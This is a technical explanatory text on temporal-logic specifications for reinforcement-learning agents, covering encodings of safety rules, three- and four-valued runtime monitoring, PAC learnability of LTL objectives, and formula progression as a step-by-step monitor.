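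For tasks with several stages, the designer can nest the untils. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* writes its task with the orange (*o*), blue (*b*) and yellow (*y*) flags this way:

¬*y* U ((*o* ∧ (¬*y* U *b*)) ∨ (*b* ∧ (¬*y* U *o*)))

The nesting rules out yellow at the step where the agent collects the first flag. If the agent collects orange first, the inner formula ¬*y* U *b* applies from that same step, so yellow has to be false there. Only the step where the agent collects the second flag remains unprotected, which does no harm as long as no two flags share a square.

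### Unrolling "always" over a fixed number of steps

If every episode has exactly T labels, "always" is just a long conjunction, and X can express it:

¬*red* ∧ X ¬*red* ∧ X X ¬*red* ∧ …

The first conjunct has no X, the second has one, and the last has T − 1, which makes T(T − 1)/2 altogether. For T = 500 that is 124,750. Since X φ ∧ X ψ is equivalent to X (φ ∧ ψ), the designer can nest the conjuncts instead:

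¬*red* ∧ X (¬*red* ∧ X (¬*red* ∧ …))

The nested form needs only T − 1 X operators, or 499 for T = 500. For a 20-step episode, like those of the car in He et al., nesting reduces the count from 190 to 19. The difference is mostly notational, because a tool that stores identical subformulas only once stores 499 distinct X-formulas for T = 500 either way. The coral rule is longer, with 997 X operators in nested form for 500 labels, because each of its 499 conjuncts contains its own X.

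An off-by-one error is easy to make because an agent that takes 500 actions passes through 501 states, so a formula for 500 labels leaves the last state unchecked. Interval operators make the range explicit. In Jackson's notation, G[a,b] φ means that φ holds at every step from a to b steps after the current one. The rule for 501 labels is G[0,500] ¬*red*, which abbreviates the long formula without making the language more expressive.

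Bounded operators are also useful inside larger rules. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) builds a bounded "until" and a bounded "always" from X and the Boolean connectives. In its example, an agent that has visited *p₁* may not visit it again until it has seen *p₂* or ten steps have passed:

G (*p₁* → (¬*p₁* U≤10 *p₂*) ∨ G≤10 ¬*p₁*)

If the bounded operators start at the current step, which is the usual convention, this formula is much stricter than the sentence. At the step where *p₁* holds, ¬*p₁* is false, so both halves of the disjunction fail unless *p₂* holds at that very step. An X after the arrow, like the one in the coral rule, moves the start to the next label:

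G (*p₁* → X ((¬*p₁* U≤9 *p₂*) ∨ G≤9 ¬*p₁*))

This version covers the ten steps after each visit. The bounded parts use only X, ∧ and ∨, so negating the rule gives an scLTL violation formula, and the outer "always" doesn't need unrolling.

Unlike F *red* and the end marker, a fully unrolled rule has the advantage of being finitary, meaning that after at most T labels it is either true or false whatever happens next. "True" means that the agent kept the rule, and every violation has a bad prefix.

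If every trace that satisfies a formula has a good prefix and every trace that violates it has a bad one, then there is a fixed number of steps within which every trace is decided. Suppose instead that there were undecided prefixes of every length. Because there are only finitely many labels, one could keep choosing a next label that still left arbitrarily long undecided continuations. The resulting infinite trace would never be decided, which is a contradiction. A designer who wants "true" to mean "kept" therefore has to accept either a fixed time limit or a formula, like ¬*red* U *end*, that some harmless traces violate.

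The limit causes trouble when episodes vary in length. If the agent reaches its goal after 80 steps, the 500-label formula is still undecided, and the designer has to pad the trace. If an episode runs longer than expected, the formula ignores the extra steps. Adding an end marker at each level solves the first problem:

¬*red* ∧ (*end* ∨ X (¬*red* ∧ (*end* ∨ X (…))))

with ¬*red* alone at the innermost level. The formula becomes true at the end of the episode or after T safe labels, whichever comes first, and it has no last-step gap.

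### Choosing between them

| Encoding of "never red" | "True" means | Dependence on the episode's end | Temporal operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| F *red* | the agent has entered a red square | none | 1 |
| ¬*red* U (*end* ∧ ¬*red*) | the episode has ended without a red label | needs a marker, and becomes true only when the marker appears | 1 |
| ¬*red* ∧ X (¬*red* ∧ …) | the first T labels contain no red | needs a known length, or padding | T − 1 if nested, T(T − 1)/2 if not |

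For a standalone prohibition, F *red* is usually the best choice. It needs no marker or episode length. Its one oddity is that "true" means the rule was broken, which is easy to document and test. The end marker is better when other software treats "true" as success, or when the designer wants a single formula for the task and the rule. Unrolling is practical mainly for short windows such as the ten-step one above.

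### Rules of order

Rules about the order of events can use U, which is already in the grammar, but ¬*lab* U *disinfect* also obliges the agent to disinfect at some point, just as ¬*red* U *end* requires the episode to end. The obligation to reach W₁ is harmless in Shah and colleagues' specification, because F W₂ already obliges the agent to reach W₂, and W₁ has to come first. If the agent may never need to enter the lab, the intended rule is ¬*lab* W *disinfect*, which the designer again has to encode in some other way.

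The violation formula is ¬*disinfect* U (*lab* ∧ ¬*disinfect*). If the lab and the station are different squares, this shortens to

¬*disinfect* U *lab*

which is the original formula with the two propositions swapped. It becomes true when the agent enters the lab without having disinfected, and it never becomes true for an agent that stays away from both.

With an end marker, the rule is ¬*lab* U (*disinfect* ∨ (*end* ∧ ¬*lab*)). The agent satisfies it by staying out of the lab either until it disinfects or through the end of the episode. The unrolled version is *disinfect* ∨ (¬*lab* ∧ X (*disinfect* ∨ (¬*lab* ∧ X (…)))), with *disinfect* ∨ ¬*lab* at the innermost level. It has T − 1 X operators, like the nested formula for "never red".

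The stricter rule, under which the agent has to disinfect before every visit, applies again each time the agent leaves the lab. A positive formula for it would need an "always" around the condition for each visit. The violation formula needs only one more disjunct, for an agent that leaves the lab and returns without disinfecting in between:

(¬*disinfect* U *lab*) ∨ F (*lab* ∧ X (¬*lab* ∧ (¬*disinfect* U *lab*)))

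On the trace ∅ {disinfect} ∅ {lab} ∅ {lab}, the first half is false because the agent disinfected before its first visit. The second half becomes true at the last label, when the agent steps back into the lab from the centre square.

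## What can be decided before an episode ends

A monitor reports the status of its formula after each label of an episode, but for much of the episode the formula could still turn out true or false. If the monitor can only report "true" or "false" during that time, later labels may prove its answer wrong. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) avoids this problem by giving LTL a third value for finite prefixes that don't yet settle the outcome.

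### Three verdicts

Their definition builds directly on good and bad prefixes. The verdict on a formula after a prefix is

- satisfied, if the prefix is good;
- violated, if the prefix is bad;
- undecided, if some continuations satisfy the formula and others violate it.

"Satisfied" and "violated" are final, so the monitor can stop as soon as it reports either one. A follow-up paper, *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008), names two requirements behind the definition. Impartiality means giving no final verdict while a continuation could still overturn it, and anticipation means giving the final verdict as soon as no continuation could overturn it. No two-valued logic is impartial, because after a single label it must assign "true" or "false" to the formula X *p*, which the next label could still satisfy or violate.

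Their software example, ¬*spawn* U *init*, has the same form as ¬*red* U *end*. A C++ program creates some of its objects before its main function starts, in an order the language does not define, and starting a thread before this initialisation finishes is unsafe. The monitor stays undecided until *spawn* or *init* occurs, and then reports a final verdict. If both occur in the same step, the verdict is "satisfied", because the formula forbids *spawn* only in the steps before *init*. The formula ¬*red* U *end* has the same gap at its last step.

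Anticipation is hard for a monitor that only combines the verdicts on a formula's parts. For example, before the first label, *p* and ¬*p* are both undecided, but *p* ∨ ¬*p* is already satisfied.

The table shows which verdicts a finite prefix can force.

| Formula | Becomes satisfied | Becomes violated | If it stays undecided forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| F *goal* | at the first *goal* label | never | the trace violates it |
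| G ¬*red* | never | at the first *red* label | the trace satisfies it |
| ¬*red* U *end* | at the first *end* label, if no earlier label contains *red* | at a *red* label without *end*, if *end* has not come yet | the trace violates it |
| ¬*red* ∧ X (¬*red* ∧ …), over T labels | at label T, if none of the T labels contains *red* | at the first *red* label among the T | impossible |

Co-safety guarantees only that every success can be recognized after finitely many steps. Some co-safe formulas, such as ¬*red* U *end*, also have bad prefixes, which no continuation can turn into a success, but F *goal* has none. No monitor can report F *goal* as violated, even if the agent has fallen into a pit with no way out, because the definition of a bad prefix covers all continuations, including those the environment makes impossible. A designer who wants the monitor to report this failure has to mention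 the pit in the formula, as in ¬*pit* U *goal*.

If a monitor stays undecided forever, the meaning depends on the formula. For a safety formula, it means that the agent kept the rule, and for a co-safe formula, that the awaited event never came. For other formulas, it may not show whether the trace satisfies the formula. Bauer and colleagues give the example ((*p* ∨ *q*) U *r*) ∨ G *p*. The trace {p} {p} {p} … satisfies it and {q} {q} {q} … violates it, but the monitor reports "undecided" at every step of both.

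No prefix is good or bad for G F *p*, "*p* is true infinitely often", so monitoring it is pointless. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if no extension of it is good or bad. scLTL formulas have no ugly prefixes, because any undecided prefix has a continuation that satisfies the formula, and that continuation must contain a good prefix. A verdict therefore always remains possible, although the agent may never bring it about.

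### Splitting "undecided" in two

Suppose an agent should reach the goal and never enter a red square, written as G ¬*red* ∧ F *goal*. This formula has no good prefix, so its monitor outputs "undecided" both for an agent that has just set out and for one that has reached the goal safely. The 2008 paper separates the two cases with a four-valued version, which keeps the final verdicts and evaluates the formula on every other prefix as if the trace ended there.

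Bauer and colleagues call the two provisional values "presumably true" and "presumably false". Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces*, use "currently satisfied" and "currently violated", which are better names because neither value predicts anything. On the trace ∅ ∅ {goal} ∅ {red}, the five verdicts are:

| Label | Three-valued | Four-valued |
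|---|---|---|
| ∅ | undecided | currently violated |
| ∅ | undecided | currently violated |
| {goal} | undecided | currently satisfied |
| ∅ | undecided | currently satisfied |
| {red} | violated | violated |

Splitting "undecided" into "currently satisfied" and "currently violated" also makes the rule "every request eventually gets an answer" worth monitoring. A three-valued monitor always returns "undecided" for this rule, but a four-valued monitor returns "currently violated" while any request is unanswered and "currently satisfied" otherwise.

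For scLTL formulas, splitting undecided prefixes into "currently satisfied" and "currently violated" adds nothing. A prefix that satisfies such a formula under the finite-trace reading is already a good prefix, so every undecided prefix is "currently violated".

The provisional values are a poor measure of safety because they depend on the encoding. Halfway through an episode without a red square, the verdict on G ¬*red* is "currently satisfied", but the verdict on ¬*red* U *end* is "currently violated" because the end marker has not appeared. The unrolled rule is also "currently violated" until label T, because its remaining X operators refer to steps past the end of the prefix. The violation formula F *red* is "currently violated" too, but here that means no red square has occurred. A display that raised an alarm at "currently violated" would therefore do so in every harmless episode under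 three of the four encodings.

### Treating the last label as the end

In LTLf, the variant of LTL for finite traces, a formula is either true or false on every finished episode, including those that an infinite-trace monitor would leave undecided.

In LTLf, X φ is always false at the last step, so the logic also needs the weak next to give sensible answers there. Winkler and colleagues write this operator X_w φ, and it is always true at the last step. If a robot finishes in the reef, its trace ∅ ∅ {coral} breaks the coral-reef rule G (*coral* → X ¬*coral*) but satisfies the version with X_w in place of X. The designer therefore chooses whether to allow this ending by picking an operator instead of a padding convention.

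"Always" depends on the weak operator as well. To evaluate it one step at a time, a monitor uses these two equivalences:

F φ = φ ∨ X F φ
G φ = φ ∧ X_w G φ

If the second line used X instead of the weak next X_w, G φ would be false at the last step and therefore at every earlier step, so no finite trace could satisfy any "always" rule. The weak next also fixes the negation rule that fails on finite traces, because ¬X φ is equivalent to X_w ¬φ.

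A formula can change meaning when a designer moves it from LTL to LTLf. X true holds on every infinite trace but fails on a trace of one label, and G F *p* comes to mean only that *p* is true at the last step. Winkler and colleagues note that every LTLf formula is monitorable in the four-valued scheme, while some LTL formulas are not. Monitorability doesn't guarantee a final verdict, though, since the verdict on G F *p* can switch between "currently satisfied" and "currently violated" for as long as the episode lasts.

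LTLf also treats the last label as the real end of the run. If a time limit stops an episode before the agent reaches the goal or a red square, F *goal* is false and G ¬*red* is true under LTLf, although the agent might have reached either one two steps later.

### Episodes that a time limit cuts off

Sometimes the step limit is part of the task. If the deployed agent will also stop after 500 steps, the episode really ends at step 500, and the simulator should switch on the end marker there. More often, the limit only keeps training or testing short, and the designer must decide what to do with episodes that are still undecided when they reach it.

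Suppose that a test of 1,000 episodes with the rule ¬*red* U (*end* ∧ ¬*red*) produces 700 satisfied, 60 violated and 240 undecided episodes.

| Treatment of the 240 | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| count them as safe | 6% |
| count them as violated | 30% |
| leave them out | 7.9% |
| record them separately | between 6% and 30% |

If episodes that reach the step limit without a violation are counted as safe, the count hides violations that would have come later, and the size of the error depends on the limit. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of entering a red square at each step does so in 9.5% of episodes of 100 steps, 39% of episodes of 500 steps and 99.3% of episodes of 5,000 steps. A violation rate therefore means little without the episode length. It is also unfair to compare the violation rates of an agent that finishes in 50 steps and one that takes 500, since the second has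 ten times as many chances to enter a red square.

Counting the undecided episodes as violated has the opposite bias, because it treats slow but harmless behaviour as a breach. It can also encourage risky behaviour in training. If running out of time is penalised as heavily as entering a red square, an agent that would otherwise time out does better to take a dangerous short cut that might let it finish.

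Leaving out undecided episodes can make the result meaningless. The only final verdict on F *goal* is "satisfied", so the success rate among decided episodes is always 100%. Similarly, the violation rate for G ¬*red* among decided episodes is always 100%, because its only final verdict is "violated".

The best option is usually to record three counts and report the range. A wide range is a sign that the limit is too short for the rule.

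Whether an episode's time limit is too short depends on how many steps it usually takes to determine the outcome. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) uses the expected conditional distance, the average number of steps needed to reach a target when the target is reachable. If successful episodes take L steps on average, at most one in ten takes 10L steps or more, by Markov's inequality. With an average of 50 steps, a limit of 500 therefore cuts off at most a tenth of the eventual successes.

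*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a measure, the ε-recurrence time, that also works for rules about what happens forever. Under a fixed policy in a finite environment, the agent eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The ε-recurrence time is the number of steps within which the agent has visited every state in such a set twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. An evaluator can run each episode for that many steps and judge it by the set the agent has settled in, with at most an ε probability of error. With ε = 0.05, 738 such episodes are enough to estimate the probability of satisfying the rule to within 0.1, with 95% confidence.

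The recurrence time is hard to know. Perez and colleagues derive a worst-case upper bound from the number of states and the smallest non-zero transition probability. For nine states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 66 billion steps. To set a usable time limit, a designer needs to know something more specific about the environment.

### Which formulas an agent can learn with a guarantee

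A learning agent faces a similar problem because it must draw conclusions about an unlimited future from a limited number of steps. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, determined exactly when this is possible under the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard. The user picks two small numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. It must do this in every finite environment, with a number of samples that grows at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

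The theorem is that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of labels is always enough to decide it. No such algorithm exists for a non-finitary formula, even if the algorithm can try any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

The proof starts from F *goal* and a very small environment. The agent is in a state with two actions, one that leads to the goal with probability p and one that leads to a dead end with probability p. Either action leaves the agent where it is with probability 1 − p. The environment has two versions, with the two actions swapped, and the agent doesn't know which version it is in.

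An agent that always picks the right action reaches the goal with probability 1, however small p is, because it can keep trying forever, while one that always picks the wrong action never reaches it. The two versions look identical until the agent has left the starting state, so until then it can only guess which action is right. The chance of leaving at least once in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| p | Tries for a 95% chance of leaving once | Chance that the right action reaches the goal within 500 steps |
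|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | about 3,000 | 39% |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | 0.05% |

Because a coin toss is right half the time, the learner needs slightly fewer samples. Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound of log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples, which is about 2,300 for p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. The bound grows without limit as p shrinks, so any number of samples fixed in advance is too small for some p, and the algorithm can't adjust that number because p is unknown.

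Prohibitions have the same problem. In an example that Perez and colleagues adapt from earlier work, the agent must stay in one state forever. One action always keeps it there, while the other lets it leave with a tiny probability p. The two actions look the same until the agent first leaves, but an agent that keeps using the second action will eventually leave. This is a problem for safety rules, which often exist to prevent rare accidents.

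Yang and colleagues extend the proof to every formula that is not finitary. Such a formula has either a satisfying trace without a good prefix or a violating trace without a bad one, so no finite prefix of that trace determines whether the formula holds. They label the small environment so that the agent follows this trace while it waits in the starting region. One exit continues the trace forever, the other departs from it, and only one of them satisfies the formula. Learning the formula then requires finding the right exit, as with F *goal*.

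The last column of the table shows why a fixed horizon removes the obstacle. If the agent has only 500 steps and p is one in a million, the right action raises the probability of satisfying the formula by only 0.05 percentage points over the wrong one. For any reasonable ε, both actions are near-optimal, and the agent doesn't need to distinguish them. For ε = 0.01, the choice matters only when p is above about 0.00002, and 150,000 tries are then enough to see an exit with 95% probability. A designer can calculate this number of tries without knowing p. Yang and colleagues handle the general case by converting any finitary formula into a reward problem with a fixed horizon, for which a PAC algorithm already existed.

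They also tested published learning algorithms for LTL on the small environment, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. For each p, the chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose from 0 towards 1 as the number of samples grew, but the rise came later for smaller p. Someone who sees only the training run doesn't know p, so they don't know when to expect the rise.

scLTL on its own therefore doesn't make a rule learnable in this sense. Making F *red* as unlikely as possible is the same problem as making G ¬*red* as likely as possible, and neither formula is finitary. Nor is ¬*red* U *end*, because nothing in the formula forces the end to come. Among the encodings of "never red", only the unrolled one qualifies. If the environment itself ends every episode by step T, though, the other encodings also have a fixed horizon in practice.

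The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every environment, so it does not imply failure in any particular one. In a simulator where every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.05, a few dozen tries of an action are usually enough to observe any given outcome.

### Guarantees that assume more about the environment

Later work recovers guarantees for formulas that are not finitary by giving the learner additional information. Given a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, the learner can calculate how many tries it needs before it can rule out a hidden exit. Perez and colleagues use the ε-recurrence time instead, and the number of samples they need is polynomial in it. Asadi and colleagues use the expected conditional distance, and extend the result to games in which one player tries to reach the target and the other tries to prevent this. Both players have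 to cooperate while learning, because otherwise the opponent could choose an action that ends every practice game immediately, and neither player would learn anything about the rest of the game.

All these quantities are properties of the environment that a designer may not know. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of guesses instead. In stage k, its algorithm assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ, and sets both ε and δ to 1/2ᵏ as well. If the true value is one in a million, the guess is low enough from stage 20 onwards. At some later stage, ε falls below the gap between the best policies and the next best, and from then on any policy within ε of optimal must be optimal. With probability 1, the algorithm returns only optimal policies after some finite stage. However, that stage depends on the unknown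 environment, so a user can't tell whether training has reached it.

A weaker guarantee applies to the learning process as a whole. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) measures regret, the accumulated shortfall from the best possible probability of satisfying the formula. Its first algorithm handles "until" formulas, which include reaching a goal while avoiding red squares. Its extension to general LTL requires the minimum transition probability as an input. Palasamudram and colleagues object that a regret-free learner may still produce non-optimal policies infinitely often.

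Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, regard a guarantee in the limit as close to the best one can hope for. Their algorithm, Quasar, is a version of Q-learning that estimates the probability of reaching the target for each state-action pair. It fixes this value at 1 for target states and 0 for other terminal states. After each step, it moves the estimate for the last action towards the best value available in the next state. Quasar never estimates transition probabilities, so for 10,000 states and four actions it keeps 40,000 values, whereas a full table of transition estimates would have 400 million entries.

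Quasar needs no numerical facts about the environment, but it assumes that the agent can't put off the end of an episode forever. The nine-square grid breaks this assumption because an agent can walk back and forth between the start and the disinfection station indefinitely. The standard remedy is to merge every region where the agent could stay forever into a single state, but this requires knowing where those regions are.

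Another option is to change what the agent maximises. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives Are PAC-Learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that an objective is learnable if, for every ε, there is a horizon after which nothing can change the score by more than ε. When the score is 1 for satisfying a formula and 0 for violating it, this condition holds only if the formula is finitary, meaning that it is always decided within a fixed number of steps. Discounted rewards meet the condition without a fixed time limit. If the agent receives a single reward of 1 at the goal and each step of delay multiplies that reward by 0.99, nothing after about 460 steps can change the score by more than 0.01.

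A discounted score differs from the probability of keeping the rule because it also depends on how quickly the agent reaches the goal. Suppose a short route reaches the goal in 10 steps with probability 0.8 and otherwise runs into a red square, while a long route always reaches the goal safely in 100 steps. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the short route scores about 0.72 and the long one about 0.37, so the agent learns to take the short route, which breaks the rule one time in five.

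## Progression: updating the formula after each step

Progression lets a monitor reach a verdict on a prefix without trying its infinite continuations one by one. After each label, the monitor rewrites the formula into a new one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. If the result is "true", every continuation satisfies the original formula, and if it is "false", none does. Otherwise, the monitor checks the new formula from the next step on and can discard the labels it has already read.

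### From pruning plans to monitoring agents

The standard reference for progression is *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning* (Bacchus and Kabanza, 2000), a paper on how to keep an automatic planner from wasting time on hopeless plans. Its planner, TLPlan, starts in the initial state and extends sequences of actions until one reaches the goal. The number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. In the blocks world, a standard test problem in which a robot arm rearranges towers of blocks, the paper's experiments suggested that planners without problem-specific advice could manage at most 11 or 12 blocks.

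Bacchus and Kabanza therefore gave the planner advice in temporal logic. For example, the planner should never take apart a tower that already fits the goal, which in simplified form is G (*good_tower* → X *good_tower*). TLPlan attaches this formula to the initial state and progresses the formula through every state it generates. When the formula becomes "false", no extension of the plan can follow the advice, so TLPlan stops extending that plan.

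The same procedure can monitor a learning agent, with the agent's episode in place of the plan. A missed violation matters more here because it may never be discovered, whereas a planner that fails to recognise a hopeless plan only loses time exploring it. Bacchus and Kabanza accepted such misses in planning to keep each check fast.

In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) use progression to monitor whether agents built on large language models follow rules such as "do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed". A language model reads the agent's inputs and outputs and decides which propositions hold at each step, and progression tracks their order. The researchers tested this on a logistics problem and in two text-based simulated worlds. Small labelling models combined with progression detected violations at least as well as frontier models that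 judged the whole log. The correct answers came from running the same monitor on perfect labels, so the experiment tested the labelling and not the progression.

### The rewriting rules

Let prog(φ, σ) be the result of progressing the formula φ through the label σ. The table omits σ on the right because it is the same throughout each rule.

| Formula | Result of progressing it through σ |
|---|---|
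| true | true |
| false | false |
| p | true if p is in σ, otherwise false |
| ¬p | false if p is in σ, otherwise true |
| a ∧ b | prog(a) ∧ prog(b) |
| a ∨ b | prog(a) ∨ prog(b) |
| X a | a |
| F a | prog(a) ∨ F a |
| G a | prog(a) ∧ G a |
| a U b | prog(b) ∨ (prog(a) ∧ a U b) |
| a R b | prog(b) ∧ (prog(a) ∨ a R b) |

The last four rules separate what depends on the current label from what the rest of the trace must satisfy. For example, F a holds if a holds now or F a holds from the next step on. The rule for X only removes the X, because the next label will be the current one when the monitor progresses the formula again.

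Bacchus and Kabanza have three more rules. The first, prog(¬a) = ¬prog(a), is unnecessary for formulas in positive normal form. The other two handle statements about objects. "Every clear block satisfies a" becomes one copy of a for each block that is clear at that step, joined by ∧, and "some clear block satisfies a" becomes the same copies joined by ∨. Both rules require a finite number of objects.

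The monitor also has to simplify the results, or it would end up with expressions such as false ∨ (true ∧ φ) and never reach a plain "true" or "false":

- true ∧ φ becomes φ, and false ∧ φ becomes false
- true ∨ φ becomes true, and false ∨ φ becomes φ
- ¬true becomes false, and ¬false becomes true

The first two lines also apply with the two sides swapped. Bacchus and Kabanza list only the simplifications for ∧ and ¬, but an scLTL monitor needs the ones for ∨ too, because the rules for F and U produce disjunctions. Simplifying early also saves work. When the program progresses a ∧ b, it can skip prog(b) if prog(a) is false.

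Bacchus and Kabanza have no rule for R. The rule in the table follows Kupferman and Vardi, who write the operator as V. The 2026 paper by Winkler and colleagues prints the rule with *a* and *b* exchanged, as prog(*a*) ∧ (prog(*b*) ∨ *a* R *b*). Since they define G *b* as false R *b*, the printed rule would turn G *b* into "false" at the first label, whatever that label contained. Their worked example correctly progresses G *a* through {*a*} to G *a*, so this is probably a misprint. But a programmer who copied the printed rule could build a monitor that reports a violation of G ¬*red* at the start of every episode. scLTL formulas contain no R, so the error affects only designers who monitor safety formulas directly.

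Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018), in *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, call progression the "after" function and include a rule for weak until. It has exactly the same form as the rule for U:

prog(a W b) = prog(b) ∨ (prog(a) ∧ a W b)

Monitors for ¬*red* U *end* and ¬*red* W *end* therefore give the same verdict after every prefix. The formulas differ only on traces where neither *red* nor *end* ever occurs, and on those traces both monitors stay undecided forever.

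The U rule also determines which version of "until" a tool monitors. Shah and colleagues define U more strictly than the progression rules they cite from Bacchus and Kabanza. Code that uses those rules therefore has the last-step gap, even if its documentation defines U differently.

The rule for p treats a proposition that is missing from the label as false. *Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) changes this rule for systems such as cars, where each component reads only its own sensors. If a component's monitor can't observe p, it rewrites p as "p was true one step ago" and can pass the formula on to a component that can observe p. An agent with a single monitor doesn't need this change if its labels are complete. If the sensor for red squares responds too late, the monitor treats the agent as having been outside the red squares at that step.

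### Monitoring one episode

With a labelling function L, the whole monitor is a short loop:

```
remaining ← the formula, in positive normal form
verdict ← undecided
s ← the start state

repeat:
    remaining ← simplify(prog(remaining, L(s)))
    if remaining is "true":
        verdict ← satisfied
        stop monitoring
    if remaining is "false":
        verdict ← violated
        stop monitoring
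    if the episode is over:
        stop monitoring
    let the agent act
    s ← the new state

report verdict and remaining
```

The loop reads the start state's label before the agent acts, and the final state's label before it checks whether the episode is over. A training loop that stops as soon as the environment signals the end would skip the final label, which contains the end marker and, if a crash ended the episode, the violation.

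When the verdict is "undecided", the remaining formula describes what could still settle it. For example, once the agent has disinfected, F (*disinfect* ∧ F *lab*) becomes F *lab* ∨ F (*disinfect* ∧ F *lab*). This is equivalent to F *lab*, so only a visit to the lab remains. Alamdari and colleagues use the remaining formula to steer their agents. When they predict a violation, they can add text based on the formula to the language model's prompt.

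The monitor also keeps a record called a witness. Each time the formula changes, the monitor stores the step number, the agent's input and output, the label and the new formula. A person investigating a violation can then look at the few steps that changed the formula instead of reading the whole log.

Because the verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" are final, the loop reports at most one violation per episode. Alamdari and colleagues have a version that resets after each violation to detect later ones. A designer who counts violations this way has to decide what the reset should discard. With F *red*, restoring the original formula after each report counts every step on a red square. With the coral rule, F (*coral* ∧ X *coral*), the same reset counts only two violations in four consecutive *coral* labels, although they contain three overlapping pairs.

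### Two traces, label by label

The first example is the repaired end-marker formula, φ = ¬*red* U (*end* ∧ ¬*red*). The U rule gives

prog(φ) = (prog(*end*) ∧ prog(¬*red*)) ∨ (prog(¬*red*) ∧ φ)

Suppose the agent produces two empty labels, followed by either {red} or {end}.

| Label | prog(*end*) ∧ prog(¬*red*) | prog(¬*red*) ∧ φ | Remaining formula | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: ∅ | false ∧ true = false | true ∧ φ = φ | φ | undecided |
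| 2: ∅ | false ∧ true = false | true ∧ φ = φ | φ | undecided |
| 3, if {red} | false ∧ false = false | false ∧ φ = false | false | violated |
| 3, if {end} | true ∧ true = true | true ∧ φ = φ | true | satisfied |

An empty label leaves the formula unchanged, because a harmless step doesn't affect what the agent has to do next. If the third label were {red, end}, both halves of the disjunction would be false, so the monitor would report a violation.

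Checking the coral rule requires remembering the previous label, because a *coral* label completes a violation only if the label before it also contained *coral*. Let φ now be the violation formula F (*coral* ∧ X *coral*), and let the trace be {coral} ∅ {coral} {coral}.

| Label | Result of the rewriting rules | Remaining formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1: {coral} | (true ∧ *coral*) ∨ φ | *coral* ∨ φ |
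| 2: ∅ | false ∨ ((false ∧ *coral*) ∨ φ) | φ |
| 3: {coral} | (true ∧ *coral*) ∨ φ | *coral* ∨ φ |
| 4: {coral} | true ∨ ((true ∧ *coral*) ∨ φ) | true |

At the first label, *coral* becomes "true" and X *coral* loses its X, which leaves *coral* as a condition on the next label. The φ after the ∨ covers the case where two consecutive *coral* labels come later. The second label is empty, so *coral* becomes "false" and only φ remains. The third label adds the condition again, and the fourth fulfils it. The formula is now "true", so the robot has broken the rule.

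The three remaining formulas match the three states of the automaton for this rule. φ means that the last label was not coral, *coral* ∨ φ means that it was, and "true" means that the rule is broken. Progression derives this record of past labels from the formula.

A violation formula can also become "false", which means the agent can no longer break the rule. For "no entry to the lab before disinfection", the violation formula is ¬*disinfect* U *lab*. At the label {disinfect}, both *lab* and ¬*disinfect* become "false", so the whole formula does too. The monitor can stop there, because this version of the rule allows every later visit to the lab.

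### Why the rewriting is correct

Bacchus and Kabanza proved that for every formula φ and every infinite trace π = σ₀ σ₁ σ₂ …,

π satisfies φ if and only if π¹ satisfies prog(φ, σ₀).

As before, π¹ is the trace without its first label. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula, so for a U b we can assume that the theorem already holds for a and b. We first show that π satisfies a U b if and only if

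- π satisfies b, or
- π satisfies a and π¹ satisfies a U b.

Suppose π satisfies a U b. Then there is a step k such that πᵏ satisfies b and πⁱ satisfies a for every i < k. If k = 0, then π satisfies b. If k > 0, then π satisfies a, and π¹ satisfies a U b because b holds k − 1 steps after the start of π¹ and a holds at each step before that.

Conversely, if π satisfies b, it satisfies a U b with k = 0. If π satisfies a and π¹ satisfies a U b, then b holds at some step j of π¹, and a holds at every earlier step of π¹. Step j of π¹ is step j + 1 of π, and a also holds at step 0 of π, so π satisfies a U b with k = j + 1.

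By the induction assumption, π satisfies b exactly when π¹ satisfies prog(b, σ₀), and likewise for a. Substituting these into the two conditions, π satisfies a U b exactly when π¹ satisfies

prog(b, σ₀) ∨ (prog(a, σ₀) ∧ a U b)

which is prog(a U b, σ₀). This completes the U case. F is the special case with "true" on the left, and the other operators are similar or easier.

Applying the theorem once per label extends it to whole prefixes. For any prefix u and infinite continuation w, uw satisfies φ if and only if w satisfies the formula that remains after u. The prefix is therefore good exactly when every trace satisfies the remaining formula, and bad exactly when no trace does.

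The prefix is good if the remaining formula is "true" and bad if it is "false". Progression is therefore sound, meaning any final verdict it reports is correct. Alamdari and colleagues note that this assumes the labels are correct.

### Late and missing verdicts

Progression is incomplete because a formula can be equivalent to "true" or "false" without simplifying to that constant. The monitor's verdict then stays inconclusive even though the prefix already determines the outcome.

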